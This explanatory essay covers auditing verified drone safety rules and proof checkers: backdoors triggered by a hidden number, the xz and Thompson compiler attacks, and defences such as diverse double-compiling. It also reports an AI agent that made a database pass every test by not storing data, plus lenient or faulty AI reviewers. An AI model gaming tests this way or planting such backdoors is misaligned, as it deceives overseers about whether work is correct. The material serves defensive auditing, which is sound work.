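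There is also good evidence for keeping kernels small. Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's kernel added nested data types, fast arithmetic and other features, and soundness bugs came with them. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models builds Lean's data types from five basic ones, which is roughly what Paulson recommends, and it caught both exploits of the equality bug. But even a kernel with very few logical rules could have a badly written cache or a counter that overflows.

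A signing authority could choose a simple logic for its specifications and also require two separately written checkers. Lean's developers are now taking a similar approach, simplifying the kernel's logic while adding more checkers.

### Certifying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most thorough public example of such an audit took about a day. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read before the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

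They applied four criteria that the Xena blog had published eight days earlier: the statement is right, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib:

*for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is 1/2.*

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Because this definition existed before the proof, Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to make the proof easier. A signing authority could get the same advantage by publishing each specification for review before any operator submits a proof.

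Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, so a fault or tampering on a single computer could not explain the result. Volunteers also wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a running record of the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives these results for 22:05 UTC on the evening of the release.

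| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compilation | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors |
| Axioms | The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Library files | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others matched the official copies byte for byte |
| Official kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, on the whole exported proof | Accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
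| con-leche, latest development version | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as released with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined to judge the proof |
| Official kernel on the exported proof, and the full comparator run | Still running |

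When the communities issued their certificate the next day, the official kernel and con-ron had also checked the exported proof.

The number of checkers mattered because Alpöge's project used Lean 4.33.1, which predates the release that closed the three September routes to False and also has the flaw that Trail of Bits found. A successful build alone would have been weak evidence. But the exported proof is plain data, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not run while other programs checked it. Those programs included newer versions of Lean, a separately written checker and verified checkers.

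The released versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they did not support one of the proof's data types, so the two refusals did not count against the proof. The development version of con-leche did support that type. An auditor relying on that version would want to confirm that the checker's soundness proof covered the new feature.

Drones could not repeat this audit before take-off, because the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes unpacked and Sutherland estimates that a full check needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. But an auditor could run it once for each new release of the drones' control program, while the drone checks a much smaller proof, like those for Linux.

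### Auditing a new version of the checker

Suppose the authority approves version 5 of the drones' proof checker to replace version 4. If operators must keep their proofs, the auditor can begin by running version 5 on every proof that version 4 accepted.

If version 5 rejects a proof that version 4 accepted, the proof may be false, and drones that rely on it may be unsafe. But version 5 may have rejected a valid proof because it is too strict or too slow. For example, lean4lean rejects seven valid proofs in the Arena, including a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The auditor should therefore check any rejected proof with a third program before grounding the drones.

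These reruns mainly show whether version 5 still accepts valid proofs. A version with a backdoor would accept them too, so the auditor also needs proofs that a correct checker would reject. These should include the exploit for every known bug in any checker for the same logic, because different developers make the same mistakes. The auditor can create many more from valid proofs, for example by changing the required distance in the statement from 10 metres to 20 without changing the proof.

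With enough test cases, the auditor doesn't have to work out the right answer to each one in advance, but can run versions 4 and 5 and an independent checker on all of them and study only the disagreements. Cai and colleagues tested Keel this way on 64 million automatically generated proofs. A proof that version 5 accepts and version 4 rejects deserves the closest attention, and the authority should be able to identify the new feature that explains the difference. Some disagreements will be harmless, as in the Arena's 30 unusual cases. The auditor should record refusals, timeouts and crashes separately from rejections.

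The auditor then has to read the changes to the source code. The bugs of 2026 suggest what to look for:

- a check that the new version removes or skips
- a case in which the checker continues although it could not determine the answer
- a stored answer that the checker reuses in a different situation
- a conclusion that it copies from the proof instead of working it out
- a counter or an input size with no limit

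Comparing two versions of a checker doesn't reveal a check that is missing from both, so somebody should occasionally read the entire checker, which is easier if it is small. If the checker is verified, the authority should also publish an updated soundness proof with every change. Breitner is doing this for con-leche as Lean's developers revise the kernel.

All of this takes time, and sometimes the new version fixes a bug that attackers already know about. In the meantime, the drones could require both versions to accept each proof:

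*accepted(both) = accepted(version 4) ∩ accepted(version 5)*

The symbol ∩ means "the part they have in common", so a proof must pass both version 4 and version 5. The fix in version 5 takes effect immediately, and a backdoor in version 5 does not let through anything that version 4 would reject. However, the drones would take longer to check each proof, and operators could not yet use any new features. A single proof could still exploit both the known bug in version 4 and a backdoor in version 5, just as the Collatz disproof exploited flaws in both Lean and nanoda. Adding an independent checker would make this harder.

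### A backdoor that waits for one number

Suppose someone has altered version 5 so that it accepts any proof that contains a particular 64-bit number. On every other input, it behaves like a correct checker. Nobody had a reason to include that number in the old proofs or the known bad proofs, so all the old proofs pass and all the known bad ones fail.

More random tests would not help much. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, so 64 million tests with one random number each would have about a 1 in 290 billion chance of including the right one. Comparing several checkers' verdicts has the same limitation, because they disagree only if one of the tests contains that number.

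Accidental bugs can be almost as hard to trigger as intentional ones. All three September bugs in Lean needed deliberately constructed input, so nobody triggered them by doing ordinary mathematics. Rerunning all of Mathlib, with its nearly 300,000 theorems, would not have revealed them.

A second, independent checker can still protect the drones in flight. When the attacker uses the number that triggers the backdoor, this checker treats it like any other number and rejects the false proof. Reading the source code may reveal the backdoor earlier, because a comparison with an unexplained constant looks suspicious. But a careful attacker would leave out a check instead, and reviewers might miss the omission or take it for an honest mistake.

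A soundness proof must cover every input, including the special number. The authority could not produce a valid proof for the altered version 5, because the proof would fail where the checker accepts something without a reason. The auditor should check any proof the authority provides with a separately written checker, since version 4 might also have a backdoor.

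## Checking that the running checker matches its published source

The drones run an *executable*, a file of machine code that a compiler produces from source code. The log entry for version 5 contains a hash of the source and a hash of the executable, and the authority's signature covers both, but neither the log nor the signature shows that the executable came from that source. Even if the source is flawless and its soundness proof is valid, someone in the authority's build office could have compiled a different version with a backdoor and logged its hash, and auditors who read the published source would find nothing wrong.

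### A backdoor in the release archive

In 2024, attackers exploited a similar gap in xz, a data compression tool that most Linux systems include. Anyone can review every change to xz's source code in its public repository, but Linux distributions such as Debian often build software from a *release archive*, a bundle of files that a project publishes for each version. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the archives for xz 5.6.0, from late February, and 5.6.1, from 9 March, contained malicious code.

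Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained how the xz backdoor worked. Most of it was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data and did nothing by themselves. The release archive also contained a build file with a line that was not in the repository. When somebody built xz from the archive, this line extracted a hidden script from the test data, and the script added the backdoor to the executable.

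The script ran only on certain Linux systems and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package, the two main package formats. Freund thought this last condition was probably meant to hinder investigators, since anyone who compiled xz by hand would have got a clean copy.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, had noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. The backdoor increased the time for a failed login from 0.3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to xz itself and published the findings on 29 March, before most distributions had put the bad versions into their stable releases. Auditors can't count on a similar slowdown, because a proof checker that secretly skips a check might even run slightly faster.

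Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but such comparisons also reveal many harmless differences. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by a Debian developer, explains that projects often remove test data from their archives or add documentation and version numbers. The xz archive also contains many automatically generated configuration files, where a reviewer could easily overlook one bad line. In Josefsson's mailing-list message *“Reproducible build” definition in OpenSSF glossary* (2025), a developer reports that he could not recreate any of the published release archives he had examined.

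Software can do part of this work. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps people check executables against source code, reported the launch of Debaudit. Debian describes it as a service that compares Debian's source packages with the original projects' files or with their repositories.

The signing authority can avoid most of the problem by building the checker directly from a logged version of the repository, with no separate archive. It should also delete the test files before the build. Deleting them would have disabled the xz backdoor, because its script needed the test data.

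### Rebuilding the program and comparing hashes

Other people can confirm that an executable came from the published source by rebuilding it. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. The authority would publish all three for version 5, including the exact compiler version and settings. Several independent groups would then build the checker on their own computers and compare their hashes with the one on the log.

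*Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the software security foundation OpenSSF, notes that reproducible builds let several parties agree on the correct result and investigate any that differ. The first honest group to rebuild the checker from its published source would catch an official who had secretly logged a different executable.

Many programs fail this test for innocent reasons. A compiler may record the build time or the name of the folder it ran in, and parallel processes may finish in a different order each time. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes how the developers of the Go programming language removed ten such sources of variation from its compiler and related tools. Since August 2023, the same source has produced identical tools regardless of which computer builds them. Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 of these builds,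 and every one matched.

A signature inside the executable can also prevent others from reproducing the executable. Reproducible Builds describes this problem for signed software modules. The results differ every time if each build creates a new signing key, and outsiders can't repeat the build if it always uses the same secret key. The authority should therefore keep its signature in the log entry, separate from the executable.

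Rebuilding is now routine for large collections of software. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages could now enter the next version's testing stage only if a separate service could reproduce them. Packages already in testing must not become unreproducible. Debian still expects to grant some exceptions, but an authority with only one or two proof checkers should not need any.

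Matching hashes are convincing only if the groups that rebuild the checker are independent. If they all use the same cloud service, for example, one intruder could alter every result. The groups also need to start from the right source. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the bad archive under the same conditions as Debian could have got the same backdoor and a matching hash. Rebuilding would not have exposed the Juniper firmware change either, since the attacker had altered the source code. If every group uses the same compiler, a backdoor in that compiler will give them all the same bad executable.

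### A backdoor with no trace in the source

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it compiles even when its own source code is clean. He began with a harmless example of how a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source.

In the C language, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose numerical code is 11. Suppose a C compiler, itself written in C, doesn't yet support \v. Its developers add a line to its source that defines \v as 11, and they compile this source with the old compiler. The new compiler supports \v, so the developers can change the line to define \v as \v. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but each compiled version of the compiler inserts it into the next.

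A backdoor can persist in much the same way. Thompson added two pieces of malicious code to a C compiler. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password Thompson had chosen. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces of code into the new executable. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the malicious code from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the infected compiler would get another infected compiler, which would still add the backdoor to the login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

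An attacker could target a proof checker instead of the login program. The compiler would recognise version 5's source and leave out one check. Neither reading the source of the checker and the compiler nor rebuilding the checker with that compiler would reveal this.

### Compiling the compiler twice

A second compiler can expose the backdoor. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a method that Henry Spencer had briefly suggested in 1998. Suppose A is the compiler executable that the authority used, and s is its published source. In the simplest case, the compiler's developers made A by compiling s with another compiler built from s. The auditor also needs a compiler T from a different developer, and then takes three steps:

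1. Compile s with T to produce a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to produce C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) is the executable that compiler X produces from s, the test is:

*B = c(s, T), C = c(s, B), and C should equal A.*

A and B will almost certainly be different files, because T translates source code into machine code in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of s, they should behave identically. For example, two C compilers would produce different machine code for a program that calculates 2 + 2, but both versions would print 4. Here, the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler, so A and B should produce exactly the same executable from s.

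Suppose A has Thompson's backdoor. T compiled B from the clean source, so B has no backdoor and doesn't put one into C. A and C therefore differ, and the test fails.

If the developers built A with an older version of the compiler, the auditor compiles the older version's source in step 1 and the current source in step 2, and somebody has to review both sources.

T only has to compile this one program correctly, without a backdoor that affects the result. It can be slow, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. The compiler under test must give the same output every time, and the auditor has to know every setting its developers used. The computer that runs the test must not interfere, and A must be the file the authority used. Wheeler proved formally that under such assumptions, a match means that A corresponds to its source. The source could still contain a backdoor, so people have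 to read it.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers:

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | No match at first, because of a bug in tcc and two bytes that it left unset in some constants; matched after Wheeler worked around both |
| A small Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Matched |
| A malicious version of the same Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Did not match; the differences included code that targeted a login program |
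| The C compiler in GCC 3.0.4, a large compiler in wide use | Intel's C++ compiler, which also compiles C | No match at first, because GCC's build process reused an old copy of one library; matched after Wheeler corrected the process |

The malicious Lisp compiler is the most important case for an auditor. A researcher had built it earlier to demonstrate Thompson's attack. It could compile the clean source into an exact copy of itself, so it passed the common test in which developers use a compiler to compile its own source and check that the output matches the original compiler.

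The other failures had innocent causes, though the cause of the one in GCC took a long time to find. Wheeler had hoped to test the copy of GCC that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Intel's compiler also could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC. An authority that wants outsiders to run this test should choose a compiler that other compilers can build, and record every detail of the build.

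To defeat the test, an attacker would need to put a backdoor with exactly the same effect into T. This is difficult if the attacker doesn't know which compiler the auditor will choose. The auditor could use several, or one released long before the compiler under test, provided the old copy is authentic. Wheeler also suggests writing a simple compiler and keeping it secret.

Testing a compiler once doesn't protect later versions. Suppose version 1 passes, and an attacker then adds a backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from that of version 3. If the developers use version 2 to build version 3, the new executable may have the backdoor even though its source is clean. Someone who reviewed only the source of versions 1 and 3 would miss it. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every release before using it to compile other programs.

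Once the compiler has passed, the auditor can use it to rebuild the proof checker and compare the rebuilt checker's hash with the one on the log. Some languages have only one compiler, so somebody may have to write a second one before the compiler can be tested. The second compiler can be slow and can leave out any feature that the first compiler's source doesn't use.

### A proof about the machine code itself

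The soundness proof for con-leche covers its source code but not its executable. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) proves soundness for the executable of a different system. That system, also called Candle, is a verified version of HOL Light, the proof assistant with a very small kernel. The proof shows that every fact Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the formal system that HOL Light uses.

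Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source code requires. CakeML's developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, where each step of the translation is a logical deduction. This produced a theorem about the particular machine code that resulted, so no ordinary compiler has to be trusted to translate the compiler's source. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes how Candle uses this compiler internally while it runs.

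If an authority approved a checker of this kind, an auditor could compare the logged executable with the machine code in the theorem. If the two matched, a backdoor in an ordinary compiler would not matter, because the proof would apply to the bytes the drone runs. The auditor should recheck the proof on another computer, since the proof assistant that first checked it also runs on compiled software.

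The theorem relies on a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does. If the real processor behaves differently, perhaps because of a design error, the guarantee may fail. Software outside the theorem also has to load the right bytes, pass the proof to the checker and leave the checker's memory alone. Something on the drone must then prevent the motors from starting if the checker rejects the proof.

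### What a drone can show about itself

The auditor now knows which executable the drone should run, and can use *remote attestation* to check which one it loaded. When the drone starts, a small program built into its chip hashes the next program before running it. Each program then does the same for the next, up to the proof checker. The chip stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.

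The auditor sends the drone a new random number. The chip signs this number and the stored hashes with a private key that should never leave the chip. Because the number is new each time, the drone can't reuse an old answer. If the signature is valid and the checker's hash matches the log, the drone loaded the approved checker when it started.

An attacker could still alter the checker in memory after it loads, and the stored hashes would not change. Someone who extracted the private key could sign the expected hashes on another machine. Attestation also depends on a trustworthy chip. A chip with altered circuits could load the approved checker, report the correct hash and then start the motors regardless of the checker's result.

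Thompson warned that backdoors become harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-hidden one in *microcode*, the instructions that control a processor from within, would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler points out that microcode is software too, so auditors can use the same methods on it if they have its source and can read the copy on the chip.

Circuits are much harder to check. Wheeler suggested in 2009 that examiners could compare a chip with its design using electron microscopes, ion beams and electrical tests. But even good chips have small defects, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms. The examiners would also need the true layout, and manufacturers sometimes change a design without telling the chip's designers and may keep the layout secret even from them. Chips also often include parts from other companies whose contracts forbid anyone to look inside. The authority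 would have to require access to the layout before it chose a chip, since better microscopes would not solve this problem.

A successful inspection of one chip also doesn't show that the next one is the same. If an attacker changed the design for a whole production run, examining a single chip could be enough to detect the change. If the attacker altered 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. But if only one drone in a fleet of 10,000 had an altered chip, a sample of 300 drones would have a 3 percent chance of including it.

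The manufacturer could make such an attack harder by giving each drone two processors from different companies. Each processor would run the checker and control its own switch on the motors' power supply, and the drone could take off only if both switches were closed. An attacker would then have to alter both processors.

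## Judging the changes that no tool can settle

Suppose the authority shortens the drone's minimum distance from 10 metres to 8. The new rule permits a flight 9 metres from somebody, which the old one forbade, so the comparison fails. That result is correct, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the change is a mistake, an attack or a sensible response to better sensors. The first rule for a new kind of machine is even harder to assess, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. People have to judge both cases. An auditor can make the questions put to them as small and exact as possible, and measure how often they answer wrongly.

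### Why weakenings hide in exceptions

A drafter who wants to weaken a rule can leave its main sentence, "stay at least 10 metres from any person", unchanged and add an exception further down. Any exception that allows something new fails the comparison, whether it is justified or harmful, so reviewers get used to failures. They may then check only that the exception has a good reason and overlook that its wording allows more than that reason justifies.

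For example, the authority might let drones fly lower over closed roads, because police sometimes close a road so that a medical drone can land. If another file defines a closed road as one that no vehicle has used for a minute, the exception also covers most quiet residential streets.

The auditor can ask the drafters to write down formally which situations they mean to allow, and then look for any others. If E stands for the declared exception, and W, N and O are the world model, the new rule and the old rule as before, the question for the solver is:

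*Is W ∧ N ∧ ¬O ∧ ¬E satisfiable?*

A solution is a newly permitted situation that the authority did not declare, such as a flight 3 metres above a child on an empty street. If there is no solution, people only have to judge E. This works only if E doesn't repeat the faulty definition, so here E should refer to the police's own closure notices.

Narrow exceptions can also add up. Exceptions for medical deliveries, roadworks and public events may each be reasonable, but together they could cover most of a city centre on a busy Saturday. Comparing the newest version with the last one without exceptions shows their combined effect.

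### From 10 metres to 8

Suppose the authority explains the new distance by saying that better sensors have cut the drones' reaction time from half a second to a quarter of a second. A review of the change could have five steps.

**Listing the counterexamples.** The solver might first return a wind of 5 m/s and a distance of 9 metres. The auditor could exclude that case and ask for another, but distances vary continuously, so the list would never end. Guessing the whole region from a few examples is quicker. In this case, the region is winds up to 12 m/s and distances of at least 8 metres but less than 10. The auditor then puts this region in place of E in the query above. If the solver finds no counterexamples outside it, the description is complete.

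**The auditor can measure what the new rule permits.** The distance falls by only 20 percent, but the space around a person that is closed to drones shrinks by almost half, because volume depends on the cube of the distance (0.8³ is about 0.51). Knowing how often drones will enter the newly opened space is more useful. Old flight records can't show this, because lawful flights in light wind stayed out of that space. The auditor could instead sample real deliveries, replan their routes under the new rule, and count the people the drones would pass at 8 to 10 metres.

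The auditor also needs to know what could happen at that distance. In the earlier calculation, a drone flying at 8 m/s needed 4 metres to react, 4 to brake and 2 for gusts. A drone with the new sensors needs only 2 metres to react, which reduces the total from 10 metres to 8.

**Reviewers should ask for a stated reason and test it.** The authority's reason supports the number only for drones with the new sensors, but the rule covers all drones. An older drone flying towards someone 8 metres away would travel 4 metres before reacting, and a gust might carry it another 2. With 2 metres left for braking, it would hit the person at √(8² − 2 × 8 × 2), or about 5.7 m/s. The authority should therefore limit the change to drones that react within a quarter of a second, and publish the sensor tests, including those in rain and poor light. Nobody could have found this problem if the stated reason had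 been "operational flexibility".

**Have a second team formalise the intention.** This team sees only the purpose of the rule, which is that a drone must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. It might write:

*d ≥ v·r + v²/(2b) + g*

Here v is the drone's speed, r its reaction time, b its braking rate and g the allowance for gusts. The auditor asks the solver for a flight that the authority's rule permits and this formula forbids. A flight by the older drone is one example. Once the authority has excluded older drones, the solver might return a new drone flying at 10 m/s, which needs 2.5 + 6.25 + 2 = 10.75 metres. Unless the world model limits drones to 8 m/s, the old 10-metre rule had the same gap, so comparing the two versions could not have revealed it.

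Two teams can disagree without either having made a mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which develops software for translating ordinary sentences into formal statements, warns that a sentence may not correspond to any single formal statement. A drone could "reach" a person by touching them or by coming within range of an outstretched arm. The solver can find a situation in which the two readings give different results, and the auditor can ask the officials responsible for the rule which reading they meant. The log entry should include their answer for the next reviewer.

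An expiry date limits the damage from a wrong decision. If the 8-metre rule is set to lapse after six months, the drones go back to 10 metres unless the authority approves it again. Going back is also easy to check, because the 10-metre rule refines the 8-metre one.

Six months without an injury can be weak evidence that the new distance is safe. If drones make 1,000 flights at that distance and injure nobody, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 flights, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without an injury. The decision to renew should therefore also depend on near misses and sensor failures, which are more common than injuries.

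### A specification with no predecessor

Suppose the authority approves its first rule for drones that clean the windows of tall buildings. The auditor can compare it with a general limit for all aircraft, such as 5 metres from any person. The new rule fails that comparison for a good reason, because these drones have to work within a metre of people sitting at their desks. The auditor can then treat the new rule as a relaxation of the general one, with "people behind closed windows" as the declared exception, and go through the same five steps.

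This doesn't help with dangers that the general rule also leaves out. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents build databases to written specifications, found that people who write specifications leave out much that seems obvious to them. One specification set a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The agent's first workable database used all 8 while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test, because nobody had told it to leave some free. After the researchers added that requirement, the same agent left about 15 percent free.

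Another agent made its database about six times faster by not storing the data. It had noticed that each test value could be computed from its key and a 16-byte seed, so it kept only the seed for each key and recalculated the value on request. The database passed every correctness test. A person discovered the trick only because the improvement was surprisingly large.

Liu and colleagues now have an AI auditor inspect the code every few rounds and add tests for any shortcuts it finds. Having an AI system search for harmful behaviour that a rule permits, as suggested earlier, is especially useful for a first specification. If asked for the fastest window-cleaning program that provably obeys the rule, the system might write one that makes the drone drop its empty water tank instead of carrying it down.

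The auditor should also test the rule on situations whose correct answer is already known. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write programs and proofs while a person reviews only the specifications. One specification defined the correct answers to a certain kind of logic program, and it gave the same results as an existing solver on all 958 small programs tested. For the drone, the test cases could be recorded flights that experts have already judged safe or dangerous.

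Even a specification that gives the right answer in every test may omit an important requirement. One of Philipp's specifications requires a proof checker never to accept an invalid proof. A checker that secretly copies its input to an outsider would satisfy it, and so would one that rejects valid proofs when it receives a hidden signal. None of the project's automatic checks looks for either backdoor, so a reviewer has to ask what else the specification should forbid. Limiting the number of drones and setting an early expiry date is also sensible for a first version, since the first months of use will probably reveal requirements that everyone forgot.

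### Why no algorithm can confirm what people meant

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no program can reliably confirm, for every text, that a formal rule matches its purpose as stated in ordinary language. This is true even in mathematics, where ordinary language is unusually precise.

In the main example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement assumes that n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution (x = n and y = 0), so the n in the definition doesn't exist, r is undefined, and a faithful translator would have to refuse the statement.

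Lean accepts a translation anyway, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so the equation holds. The formal theorem is true even though the textbook's sentence has no definite meaning.

To know when to refuse, the translator must determine, for any equation the textbook might contain, whether there is an n for which it has no solution. Polynomial equations with nine unknowns can represent the behaviour of any computer program, so that the equation for n has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Determining whether the equation has no solution for some n therefore means determining whether the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can do that for every program, even with a hypothetical device that could tell whether any given program stops on any given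 input. Bastounis and colleagues also construct an endless series of still harder versions.

The proof is about a single translator that must give an answer for every text in an infinite family. It doesn't rule out checking one particular text, and a translator that may answer "I don't know" could still be useful. A drone rule can contain the same kind of hidden assumption. Suppose a rule requires the drone to stay within 50 metres of the nearest charging station, with distances in whole metres. If a region has no charging stations, the set of distances is empty, Lean returns 0, and the drone complies wherever it flies. A reviewer who thinks to ask what happens without a charging station can find the problem in a minute.

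The theorem is also limited to whether a text has a definite meaning. A rule can have a definite meaning that nobody wanted, like the one that protected only people in front of the camera. Software can't rule this out either because, as Kallel and El Louadi explained, it can compare a rule only with an intention that somebody has written down.

A log entry's plain-language explanation may also differ from its formal text, even when one organisation wrote both. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof still establishes its main theorem by a slightly different route, but it doesn't check the paper's version of that step. A drone's hardware enforces only the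 formal text, so an auditor should check the explanation against it.

### Rules written only in prose

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they will test for and which safeguards a powerful model needs. These frameworks are specifications written in ordinary language, with numbered versions. For example, *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI systems' research judgement, cites version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 2026. A solver can't compare two such versions, but a reviewer can do a similar comparison by hand.

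The reviewer splits the old version into single commitments, each stating who must do what, when and under which conditions. For each one, the reviewer looks for a passage in the new version that implies it. Suppose the company changes "We will test every model before release" to "We will test models before release where appropriate". The new sentence is longer and sounds just as responsible, but it is weaker because the company may now release a model without tests whenever it considers them inappropriate.

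The reviewer should start from the old version, because a deleted commitment leaves no trace in the new text and the company's own list of changes may not mention it. Once the reviewer has found a weaker commitment, the company should answer the same questions as for the drone: what it may now do that it could not do before, why, and when it will reconsider.

### How well reviewers do

Philipp's project provides good evidence that independent reviewers can find what automatic checks miss. One of its specifications describes how a verification tool turns programs into questions for a solver, and an automatic validator uses this specification to check each translation. The specification went through six independent reviews before the project adopted it. Four found holes, although the validator had reported full success in every round. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a working attack in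 which two programs read the same unusual symbol differently, so a false result was both validated and certified.

The reviewers were AI agents, nearly all running the same model, so they may share blind spots even though they worked in separate sessions and could not see each other's output. Two reviews found no holes, but nobody knows how many remain. The four reviews that found holes are more convincing because each produced a counterexample that others could run.

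AI models do much worse when they have to give an overall opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

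With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so most of the scores are consistent with guessing. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also overstates how well people judge, because the benchmark leaves out close calls. Across all comparisons, before any discussion, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Research proposals are different from safety rules, and an auditor who can use a solver has a big advantage over someone comparing two plans for experiments. But the last step in judging the 8-metre rule, deciding whether faster deliveries are worth the added risk, requires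 the same kind of overall opinion.

Discussion seems to help. Among researchers who felt strongly confident after discussing a proposal, agreement rose to 68 percent. Some of the original disagreements arose only because one person had misread the text. Auditors could likewise write down their own judgement of a rule before hearing anyone else's, then revise it afterwards.

AI reviewers can also be far too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, correctly identified all the research proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4 percent of those they considered weak. An auditor who tested such a reviewer only on good rules would miss this leniency. A harsher prompt raised the share of weak proposals it caught to 55.6 percent but lowered the share of sound ones it recognised to 74.4 percent.

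Using AI to check AI translations has gone badly wrong at least once. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that its system had formalised 56 percent of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, read the formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

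### Planting bad entries

An authority can test how good its own auditors are by giving them entries it knows to be bad. Results from other fields can't replace this test. Someone outside the audit team copies the log, adds weakened rules, and lets the auditors review the copy as usual. The copy needs its own signing key that no drone accepts, because otherwise the test would put dangerous rules into use. The organiser should publish a hash of the list of planted entries beforehand, so that nobody can change the list after seeing the results.

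Suppose the organiser plants 60 bad entries and the auditors find them all. If they really miss a fraction p of such entries, and each one is an independent test, the probability of this result is

*(1 − p)⁶⁰.*

For p = 5 percent, this is about 4.6 percent. A team that misses one bad entry in 20 would therefore get a perfect score less than one time in 20, so the organiser can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. The same calculation gives limits for other results:

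| Planted entries | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits apply only to defects like those planted. If all 60 planted entries change the 10 in a distance rule to a smaller number, a perfect score doesn't show whether the auditors would catch contradictory world models or altered definitions of "person". If the organiser plants ten entries of each of six kinds and the auditors find them all, the limit for any single kind is still about 26 percent.

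A test by Philipp shows how an average can mislead. The project planted 61 defects to see which ones its automatic checks would stop, and 14 of them, or 23 percent, initially got through. None of the 44 defects that targeted the verified proof checkers or the translation validator got through. All 14 were among the 17 that targeted the rules and ordinary programs around those tools, such as the one that prevents agents from editing an approved specification.

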